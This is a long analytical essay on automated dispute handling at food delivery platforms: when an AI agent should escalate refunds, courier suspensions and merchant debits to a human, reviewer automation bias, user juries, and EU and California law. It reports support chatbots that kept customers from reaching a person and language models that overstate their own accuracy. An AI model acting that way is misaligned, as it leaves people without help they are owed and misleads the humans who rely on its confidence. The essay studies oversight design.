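The platform should then let the courier respond before it imposes a penalty. Waiting two days to collect a 100-yuan fine costs the platform almost nothing. A credible safety complaint may justify an immediate restriction, but the platform should limit it to the risk, review it quickly and pay the courier for lost work if the complaint proves unfounded.

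A chance to respond is useful only if the response can change the decision. A driver quoted by the Asian Law Caucus says that a passenger accused him of blackmail after he drove back to return the passenger's phone, and that Lyft permanently deactivated him even though he offered dashcam video. This is only his account, but a platform should at least watch the video and explain why it didn't change the result.

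A refund alone should never count against a courier. When an agent refunds the muffin without knowing what happened, it should record the cause as unknown. Otherwise the refund becomes evidence against a courier who may have delivered the bag directly and still sealed.

Counting unexplained refunds can make an honest courier look worse than a thief. Suppose two couriers each deliver 1,000 orders. The honest one collects from restaurants that forget something in 4% of orders, which leads to 40 missing-item reports. The thief collects from restaurants that forget something in only 1% of orders and steals from another 2%, which leads to 30 reports. A platform that flags any courier with 35 or more reports would flag the honest courier and miss the thief.

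As with customers' scores, the platform would do better to compare each courier with others who pick up from the same restaurants. The honest courier's 40 reports would then be normal, while the thief's 30 would be three times the expected number. That would be a good reason to investigate the thief, but not to deactivate anyone without asking what happened.

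## When should a person take over the case?

Staff are too slow and expensive to investigate every missing item, although ideally a person would weigh every courier's explanation. The platform therefore needs criteria for which cases the agent should escalate.

### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Mould, injury or harassment, however small the refund | Dangers the customer describes in ordinary words, and lost income |
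| Amount | Expensive single mistakes | Small debits and complaints that add up |
| Model's uncertainty | Cases the model finds hard | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |
| Conflict between accounts | A restaurant that says it packed the muffin | Every case in which nobody asked the restaurant |
| Request by a party | Mistakes the customer notices and objects to | Harm to people outside the chat, and customers who give up |
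| Consequence for an absent party | Merchant debits and penalties for couriers | Mistakes that hurt only the customer, such as a wrongly refused refund |

Grab's model sends food-safety complaints to a human because of the type of harm involved, before it works out any refund. This makes sense because the refund for a mouldy sandwich may be small while the kitchen that made it is still serving other people. The rule also works when the model has high confidence that it can handle the case. But the model has to detect the danger from what the customer writes. It could classify "I asked for no peanuts and there were peanuts" as an ordinary wrong-item complaint, although the customer may be having an allergic reaction.

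A limit on the refund amount applies to each payment separately, so it does not account for earlier reports against the courier. If a platform suspends couriers after 35 missing-item reports, a 35th report about a missing muffin leads to a refund of only 3 and the courier's suspension.

Conflicting accounts justify a closer look, but a human reviewer who sees only the same chat and photo as the agent can't tell what was in the bag either. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied a similar problem in content moderation, where models check posts and videos against a policy. They let the model give two kinds of "inconclusive" answer, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. In a delivery dispute, an agent might be able to get missing evidence itself by phoning the restaurant, but an unclear policy needs a person with the authority to interpret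 it.

The consequence for an absent party deserves the most weight, because nobody in the chat is likely to object on that party's behalf. Platforms don't always involve a human, even when the consequence is severe. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over driver suspensions that it found involved no human. Euronext reports that Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations. But a platform that escalated every case affecting an absent party would have to review even small deductions from a restaurant, so it needs some way to weigh the harm against the cost of a review.

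### A rule for escalating

A simple rule is to escalate when

(p_model − p_human) × L > c

Here p_model is the chance that the agent decides the case wrongly, p_human is the chance that a reviewer does, L is the harm from a wrong decision and c is the cost of a review. The bracket is how much a review reduces the chance of an error, so the left side is the average harm that a review prevents.

Suppose the agent is wrong in 12% of cases, reviewers are wrong in 5%, and a review costs 2. The 12% is close to how often DiDi's RideJudge disagreed with human reviewers on hard cases, and the other figures are invented.

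| Decision | Harm of an error | Harm a review prevents | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 4 | 4 | 0.07 × 4 = 0.28 | Automate |
| Suspension that costs a courier 400 | 400 | 0.07 × 400 = 28 | Escalate |

With these error rates, a review is worth its cost if a mistake would cause harm valued at more than about 29. A mistake in a case about a mouldy sandwich could easily exceed that if the platform counts the harm to the kitchen's next customers.

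*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for an AI agent that can pass its work to a stronger model. The agent should hand over when its chance of being right falls below q − c/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right. With a human reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the agent should decide the suspension case itself only if it is at least 94.5% likely to be right. For the refund of 4, the threshold is 45%. If there are only two possible verdicts, an agent that is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one, so its chance of being right never falls below 45% and a review of that refund is never worth its cost.

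*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler version that assumes the human is always right. This assumption suits tasks where the aim is to match the human's preference, but people who review disputes make mistakes too. In the example, the simpler version would escalate every case with more than about 17 at stake, including many where the review costs more than it saves.

Shaikh also points out that it can be better for the agent to continue than to hand over the case at once, because new evidence may settle the question. If a call to the restaurant costs 0.20 and often reveals what happened, the agent should call before spending 2 on a reviewer.

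The platform should apply the rule separately to each consequence of a case. The agent can refund the 35th muffin immediately but leave the courier's suspension to a person. That person should review the 34 earlier reports, since at an error rate of 12% the agent would have blamed the wrong party in about four of them.

### Whose losses count

The rule goes wrong if L includes only the platform's losses. Suppose a suspended courier costs the platform 10 to replace. Under the rule, a review is then worth 0.70, so the platform automates a decision that may cost an innocent courier 400. The problem is even worse for merchant debits. A wrongful debit saves the platform money, at least until the restaurant complains or leaves, so the rule would never lead to a review.

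Companies do calculate the cost of errors this way. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a moderation mistake from the projected revenue lost when customers leave after undetected errors. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. Under the simpler rule, which assumes a perfect reviewer, a review would be worthwhile only if the decision was at least 64% likely to be wrong. If harm to other people made each error ten times as costly, that threshold would drop to 6.4%.

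It is difficult to estimate someone else's loss in money, and a figure of 400 for lost wages leaves out the stress of unpaid rent. But even a rough estimate is better than counting the loss as zero.

### When the model is too sure of itself

The rule also needs a realistic value for p_model. Suppose an agent reports that it is 97% sure, but its verdicts in similar cases are right only 88% of the time. If the platform uses 97% as p_model, the agent seems more reliable than a reviewer who is right 95% of the time. The left side of the rule becomes negative, so the agent keeps the case however much the courier stands to lose.

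Language models often overestimate their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then to act on the prediction or escalate it. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and test condition. The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but the researchers inferred from how often the models escalated that their estimates of it ranged from 76% to 97%.

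Models also differed in how cautious they were. GPT-5 mini escalated about half the time when its accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5 nano still escalated half the time when its accuracy was 91%. These are small models from 2025, but the gap between them suggests that a platform could unintentionally change how many cases reach a human by switching models, even within the same company and generation.

Training can teach a model to apply the rule. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to work out the expected costs made the right choice almost every time when the researchers told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made up its own and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The platform therefore has to measure the agent's accuracy on past disputes of each type and give the agent the result.

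Sending cases to a person whenever a model's raw confidence falls below a threshold can cost more than never sending them. In one of Bachar and colleagues' text tests, trusting every answer from GPT-4o mini would have cost $127, while using the best simple measure of its confidence led to so many unnecessary reviews that the total was $132. Using a small separate model that combined several warning signs cut the total to $38. The gains were smaller on videos, and some models showed none.

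No confidence threshold catches errors that the model makes with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests when one model should pass a judgement to a stronger one, counts these errors separately for this reason. A delivery platform would also need to review a random sample of the cases its agent was sure about. The paper also shows why a platform should check many cases before it sets a threshold. Under one cautious method, using 384 checked cases instead of 96 reduced the typical share of cases escalated from 32% to 13% and also lowered the measured risk.

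### Customers who couldn't reach a person

In March 2026 Nalini Unagar, a food blogger in India, complained on X about Zomato's support chat. She had told the chatbot that her order was wrong, and it asked for a picture to help "resolve your issue with the restaurant". She sent pictures, but the chatbot offered no solution and only said it would do better next time. NDTV reports that Zomato's support account replied publicly and asked her to send the order ID in a private message so it could check.

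Other customers responded with their own stories. One claimed that a courier had driven 35 km in the wrong direction with a birthday cake while the bot replied that the order was on its way. Another said support staff had promised to compensate them once their late order arrived, but when it did, the app marked it as delivered and they couldn't reopen the chat.

A month earlier, the journalist Abhishek Anand had posted that the chatbot wouldn't connect him to a human even when he described a "medical emergency". He had ordered juice for low blood sugar. The reply he shared also asked for his order ID. Negi (2026) notes in *Zomato Under Fire* that Zomato hadn't publicly confirmed whether it had removed its human support agents.

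These individual accounts don't show how often customers get stuck, and people whose refunds arrive promptly rarely post about it. But if Unagar's account is accurate, the bot neither decided her claim nor passed it on. An agent that doesn't answer a customer with a valid claim is certain to be wrong, so in the earlier example, even for a small refund, a review would prevent 0.95 × 4 = 3.80 of harm, which is more than the 2 it costs.

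Platforms have good reasons to keep handovers low. Grab avoids roughly 32,000 manual tickets a month, which would save it 64,000 if each ticket cost 2, and customers wait less. Meituan wants fewer handovers too. But the handover rate also falls when customers give up, so a platform that rewards its agent or its support managers for a low rate should contact some of the customers who never reached a human and find out what happened to their complaints.

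### Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

A human reviewer may approve whatever the agent recommends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount information that contradicts them.

The amount of work it takes to disagree with an AI affects how often reviewers do it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A platform risks the same problem if reviewers can approve a suspension with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it.

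These participants were online workers with no stake in the figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias in similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Support staff also know their job, so they may be less prone to this bias, but they may have to work through cases quickly.

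The volume of cases may matter too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined code reviews at one company where AI was writing more of the code. The share of reviews with a written human comment fell, while the share of silent approvals stayed flat. A silent approval can be correct, and code differs from disputes, but written comments could easily become less common in a support team that has to clear a growing queue.

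Even partial automation bias makes review harder to justify. Suppose reviewers would be wrong 5% of the time on their own, but accept 80% of the agent's mistakes when they see its recommendation first. If they never overturn a correct verdict, the error rate after review is 80% of the agent's 12%, or 9.6%. Review then prevents an error in only 2.4% of cases instead of 7%, so the harm at stake has to exceed about 83, instead of 29, to justify it.

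Rushed reviews also cost less, but they can prevent much less harm. At a wage of 15 an hour, a review cost of 2 pays for eight minutes, which is enough to read the chat and check the records but probably not to reach both the restaurant and the courier. A one-minute review costs only 0.25, but if it lowers the error rate from 12% to 11%, it prevents 4 of harm in the suspension example, compared with 28 for the full review. The extra seven minutes are well worth their cost of 1.75 because they prevent another 24 of harm.

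Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków manually investigated every sign of possible fraud by drivers. The court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling.

Reversal rates alone can't show whether reviews work. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that in the New York survey of deactivated drivers, 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft were still deactivated. Like Chicago's reinstatement figure, this doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong.

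A platform could test whether its reviewers catch the agent's mistakes by mixing 50 old cases into their normal work, each with a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation. If the reviewers corrected only ten, the platform would know that its human check was failing. It could also have some reviewers decide before they see the agent's verdict, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who see it first.

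### Juries of users

Some Chinese platforms ask their users to settle disputes. On Meituan, a merchant who considers a bad review unfair can ask volunteers to vote on whether the review should appear. The volunteers see the review, the order details, the delivery time, earlier negotiations and the merchant's defence. If more than 11 people vote, the majority decides. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that more than 6 million people have registered. Volunteers need a verified account and recent orders, and must first get through five practice cases.

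Meituan's juries give restaurants a hearing, which they often don't get in a refund chat. But the juries decide whether a review stays up, not who pays for a missing item. One juror noticed that the courier's view was missing, even though couriers are often central to these disputes. Another complained that people vote for whoever is funnier or sounds nicer.

The best published results come from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where juries decided refunds. *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) analysed more than 630,000 cases from 2016 to 2018. A typical case collected enough votes in 73 minutes, while Taobao's own staff normally took three to four business days.

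Sellers worried that juries would favour buyers, since 80% of the jurors were buyers. Seller jurors were about 10% more likely than buyer jurors to side with a seller. But most of this bias disappeared as jurors gained experience, and Kwan and colleagues estimate that it changed the outcome in no more than 2% of cases. Larger juries helped only a little, because they brought in more beginners. In simulations, sending close cases to experienced jurors worked better and reduced the effect of the bias by at least 40%.

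How quickly a jury can decide a case depends on having enough volunteers. Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, uses panels of 17 jurors. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 disputes decided by panels of the same size on an unnamed platform, where filling a panel typically took several days. Sellers won 62.6% of the cases. Only 13.9% of the verdicts were unanimous, and about 9% were decided by a single vote. The past votes of 14 jurors matched the final verdict 80.3% of the time, which slightly overstates their agreement because each juror's own vote had counted towards the verdict.

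Language models agreed with the juries much less often. Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model tested, matched 63.5% of verdicts, while a program that always sided with the seller would have matched 62.7%. Gemini's mistakes mostly favoured buyers. Its published scores imply that it found for the buyer in about 60% of cases, compared with 37% for juries, and that it agreed with barely half of the verdicts for sellers. This fits the worry that agents are too ready to believe customers. However, a jury's verdict isn't necessarily correct, and these models date from late 2025.

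Sun and colleagues then had a model play all 17 jurors, discuss each case and consult earlier decisions. This raised agreement to 72.9% but used about 14 times as much text as Gemini 3 Pro working alone. The simulated jury was still less reliable than one ordinary volunteer.

Human juries look useful for questions of judgement, such as whether a squashed cake is bad enough for a full refund. They can't establish whether a missing muffin was put in the bag, and 17 people are too many to decide a refund of 3, even if they work for coupons. They are also a poor choice for accusations of harassment or theft, because many strangers would read the details.

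### What a reviewer must be able to see and change

A reviewer needs the original evidence, because an agent's summary can repeat the mistake the review is meant to catch. In the case of the missing muffin, this evidence is the customer's own words and photo, the menu at the time of the order, the collection and delivery times, and statements from the restaurant and the courier in the languages they used. The reviewer should also see which rule the agent applied and who would bear the cost. It would help against automation bias if the reviewer saw the agent's verdict only after reaching a provisional decision.

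If nobody has asked the restaurant or the courier, the reviewer must be able to ask them and pause the penalty while waiting for a reply. The people affected need to know enough to reply. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 95 platform workers in the United States and found that workers who can't see how an algorithm manages them have extreme difficulty challenging its decisions.

The reviewer also needs the power to change every result of the case. Support software might let the reviewer change the customer's refund but not the merchant's debit. Or it might let the reviewer cancel the debit but not remove the missing-item report from the courier's record. The courier would then still have 35 reports and a suspended account, even though the reviewer had found that the courier did nothing wrong.

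## What does the law require of automated dispute decisions?

Some laws already give reviewers this kind of power, but a person's rights depend on their role in the dispute and where they live. The strongest European Union rules protect couriers who face suspension, while a California law on food delivery mainly protects customers. Restaurants have weaker rights, and neither of the EU's main laws on how platforms treat businesses gives them a hearing before a platform debits them.

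### Suspending a courier in the EU

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule covers self-employed couriers as well as employees, and a platform can't avoid it by having another company run the software.

The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The courier can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so, and can also request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or ceasing to use it.

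The platform's deadline for correcting a mistake can pass before its reply to the courier is due. It must correct a mistaken decision within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from the courier's request for a review to reply. If it suspends a courier on the 1st of the month and the courier asks for a review on the 10th, the correction is due by the 15th and the reply by the 24th.

The European Union's directive doesn't require the platform to hear from the courier before suspending them. It also sets no minimum for how closely the human must examine the case, so a platform might argue that one click to approve an agent's recommendation is enough. Courts may reject that argument, given how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the work of Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

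Platforms must also tell couriers which kinds of data their automated systems use, which factors matter most and what can lead to a suspension. This is easy when the rule is to suspend a courier after 35 missing-item reports, but much harder when a language model weighs a complaint, a photo and a route, because the model has no fixed weighting of the evidence that the platform could publish. The model's own explanation may be fluent without reflecting how it reached its decision.

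Automated systems also may not process data about a courier's emotional or psychological state. An agent could phone a courier to ask about a disputed order, but it couldn't count a nervous voice against them.

At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect couriers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff who carry it out must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection is useful because a support manager who wants to clear a queue may object to a reviewer who keeps reopening cases.

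### Most countries missed the deadline

A directive binds governments, which then have to write it into national law. Until they do, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft law, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

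Italy's decree took effect on the day of the deadline. It voids any decision by software alone to deactivate a courier. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) describes one exception, an automatic block of up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud or the use of a stolen account.

Italy's exception for preventing fraud is practical, because a thief who takes over an account overnight can do a lot of damage before a reviewer starts work. But the EU directive's rule on human decisions contains no such exception, so a court might find that the directive doesn't allow Italy's. Couriers are also often accused of fraud. If "preventing fraud" includes a customer's claim that the courier stole food, an agent could still cost an innocent courier three days' pay.

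Fines in Italy normally run from €3,000 to €10,000, but can reach €60,000 if the violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns a matter as serious as pay or dismissal. These fines are small for a large platform, but complying also costs little. If a review costs €2, as in the earlier example, €60,000 would pay for 30,000 reviews. A platform would save money by breaking the rule only if it suspended a huge number of couriers or didn't expect to be caught.

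A July draft of the decree gave platforms 15 days to provide a written explanation after a worker asked for one, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*. The Italian union Unione Sindacale di Base, in *Rider* (2026), welcomed the draft's ban on fully automated suspensions and its right to a review. But the union argued that the decisive question was whether couriers would count as employees, and that the draft didn't do enough to end false self-employment.

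### The older rule behind Uber's fine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still covers couriers in the other EU countries, because it applies directly in every member state. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the GDPR allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

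Article 22 covers decisions made by software alone, so it may not apply if a human makes the final decision, even if an agent wrote the recommendation. The newer directive partly closes this gap, because its rights to an explanation and a review also cover decisions that software only supported.

The Dutch data protection authority based its €825 million fine against Uber on Article 22. It found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This contradicts Uber's statement that it never automated permanent deactivations. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

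The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, so a driver it suspended in 2018 might still be waiting for a final ruling eight years later. The €825 million fine is large enough to worry any platform, but it doesn't help a courier who needs to work this week. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

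Article 22 of the GDPR applies to food delivery. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy, €5 million, partly over automated decisions about couriers. The case did not depend on a language model, but a platform that replaced its old software with an agent would face the same rule.

Seattle's deactivation ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, goes further than EU law in one respect. It generally requires platforms to give couriers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, as well as a fair investigation and a human review. Platforms can act sooner for egregious misconduct. Two weeks' notice would let a courier collect evidence while still earning.

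### Refunds and human support in California

The California Legislature's *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025) requires a platform to give customers a clear way to contact a natural person. The platform can use an automated system to handle complaints, but if that system can't address a customer's concern, the customer must be able to reach a person promptly. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tasting Table's *California Cracks Down On Food Delivery Apps In 2026, With New Protections*.

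The Zomato customers who couldn't get past a chatbot would have had a good complaint under AB 578. But the law doesn't define when an automated system has failed to address a concern, so an agent that politely refuses a valid claim and gives a reason has arguably addressed it. The separate duty to offer a way to contact a person should help, although the law doesn't require that person to have the power to change the refund.

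If an order never arrives or the customer gets the wrong order, the platform must refund everything, including fees, taxes and the tip. It doesn't have to if the customer caused the failed delivery, or if it finds evidence that the request "may be fraudulent". That standard is low enough that a platform might treat a flag from an image detector as evidence, although only 27% of flagged customers in the earlier example had cheated.

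If part of an order is missing, the platform may charge only for "the portion of the order the customer received", and must reduce the related taxes, fees and tip. This rule has no exception for fraud, so a platform that doubted the missing-muffin claim would have to argue that the order was complete. In both situations, the customer can ask for the money to go back to the original payment method. Platforms often offered credit towards future orders instead, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces AB 578 to Strengthen Consumer Protections on Food Delivery* (2025).

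When a platform refunds the tip on a failed order, the law also bars it from taking the money back from the courier. The restaurant's payout has no similar protection. AB 578 requires the platform to refund the customer but doesn't specify who pays for the food, so a platform could comply by debiting the restaurant.

Under AB 578, a platform may still remove a customer it reasonably suspects of fraud, and the law sets out no appeal. So someone who happened to have several orders go wrong, or whose photo was wrongly flagged, could lose their account as well as the refund.

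### Promises that the company has to keep

Customers may also have a claim when an agent gives them wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a passenger he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

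A delivery platform would probably have as much trouble blaming its agent as Air Canada had blaming its chatbot. But Jake Moffatt won because he had relied on the chatbot's mistake when he bought his ticket, so the ruling doesn't make every promise of a refund binding. The simulated customer whom Meituan's agent promised a refund for dry food had already received the meal, and may not have lost anything by relying on the promise. A customer would have a stronger case if they had missed a deadline to dispute the card payment because the agent told them the money was on its way. The tribunal's decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere, though its reasoning is sensible.

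### Does EU law cover a merchant debit?

Two EU laws look as though they should help restaurants. They are the 2019 platform-to-business regulation, which covers fairness for businesses that sell through online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022.

The platform-to-business regulation requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts, suspends or ends its service to a business. A debit of 3 does none of these, since the restaurant can keep selling. The regulation's complaint rules are broader and cover measures by the platform that relate directly to its service and affect the business, which plausibly includes a debit. The platform must consider the complaint and give an individual answer in plain language, unless the platform is a small company.

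So under these rules a restaurant can probably demand a proper answer after a debit, but it has no right to be heard beforehand, to have a human decide, or to get its money back while it waits. It may lose even the right to an answer, because the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

The Digital Services Act has stronger complaint rules, but they are poorly suited to order disputes. Platforms must let users challenge certain decisions free of charge for six months, and may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. These decisions include restrictions on payments, but the rules apply only when the platform acts because something the user posted was illegal or broke the platform's terms. A restaurant could use them if the platform removed its menu over a misleading photo, but they don't appear to cover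 a debit for a muffin that the kitchen forgot to pack.

Self-employed couriers who count as "business users" of a platform don't get the new rights to an explanation, written reasons and a review under the European Union's directive. The older platform-to-business regulation applies to them instead, so repealing it could leave them with less protection. They would still have the right to have a human decide whether to suspend them.

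### The missing muffin in Italy and California

Suppose the customer, the restaurant and the courier in the muffin dispute each want to know what they can demand. The table uses the breakfast set from that dispute, which is priced at 12, with the muffin accounting for 3.

| | Italy | California |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The missing muffin, or a price reduction in proportion to its value | To pay only for what arrived, with the refund to the original payment method, and to contact a person |
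| Restaurant, if debited | Probably an individual answer to a complaint | A breakdown of the transaction's price and fees, but no rule in AB 578 on who bears the refund |
| Courier, if the complaint goes on their record | Information on how complaints affect their account | A breakdown of their pay |
| Courier, if the platform ends their access | A decision by a human, written reasons and usually a review | An appeal |

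EU rules on consumer sales give the Italian customer a claim against the seller, which is usually the restaurant. The rules reduce the price in proportion to the lost value, which suggests a refund of €3. Proposition 22, a 2020 California law on app-based drivers, gives the courier a right to appeal when a platform terminates their contract.

The amount is less clear in California. "The portion of the order the customer received" could mean a charge of 9 or 8, depending on whether the platform subtracts the muffin's share of the set price or its menu price. But the items that arrived would cost 12 if bought separately, which is what the customer paid for the set. A platform could therefore argue that it owes nothing, though that would be an ungenerous reading of a consumer protection law. AB 578 doesn't explain how to price part of a set meal, so in practice the answer may depend on the agent's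 instructions.

The customer and the platform may also disagree about how to classify a wrong item. If the bag held a croissant instead of a muffin, the customer might call it the wrong order and demand all 12 back. The platform would presumably call it a partly fulfilled order and refund about 3. The platform's reading seems fairer, especially if the restaurant pays.

### Cost, speed and who bears the delay

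Platforms' best argument for automation is that most disputes are small and customers want a quick answer. California's AB 578 lets an automated system handle the complaint first, and the EU directive doesn't require a human to approve a customer's refund.

The industry was split on AB 578. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists Uber among the bill's supporters, alongside the state's federation of labour unions. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Uber's backing suggests that a large platform can afford to keep some human support staff, perhaps because the law lets it route people through a chatbot first. A smaller rival with fewer complaints might find it harder to keep someone available at all hours.

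The need for speed is a better reason for an emergency block than for a permanent penalty. If a customer reports that a courier threatened them, the platform can't wait two weeks to act. The EU's rule still allows a fast decision, because a trained person on a night shift can suspend the courier's account in minutes and ask for their version of events afterwards. The platform has to pay for that shift, but without it the courier is harmed by the software's mistakes.

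Simet and Bacciarelli, who draw on Human Rights Watch's research with gig workers, are more concerned about governments' delays. They argue that workers shouldn't have to establish their rights one lawsuit at a time, and want the Commission to act against countries that missed the deadline. The EU's top court can fine such countries. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a different directive, on whistleblowers, late. These fines put pressure on governments but don't compensate the workers who lost out.

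### Small losses that add up

The biggest gap is for losses that are individually too small to trigger these protections. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a decision significantly affects a person, and a debit of 3 almost certainly doesn't. The GDPR also protects only people, so a restaurant that operates as a company can't use it to contest its own losses.

Yet if the platform wrongly debited the restaurant in the earlier example on 4 in every 100 orders, the restaurant would lose 6% of its profit. Over 10,000 orders, that would be 400 separate decisions, each too small for Article 22 to cover.

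If a platform suspends a courier after 35 missing-item reports, the directive requires a human to make that decision, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to check the earlier reports when the agent records them. By the time a person reviews them, the courier may have forgotten most of those deliveries, and the restaurants may have deleted their videos.

Reviewing every small debit or report would cost too much, so a better rule would apply to their total. Once a restaurant's debits passed a set amount in a year, or the reports against a courier were halfway to triggering a suspension, the platform would have to notify them and have a person check a sample. The directive's evaluation every two years might reveal a pattern in the reports against couriers, but it doesn't cover restaurants, and a problem could continue for up to two years before the next evaluation.
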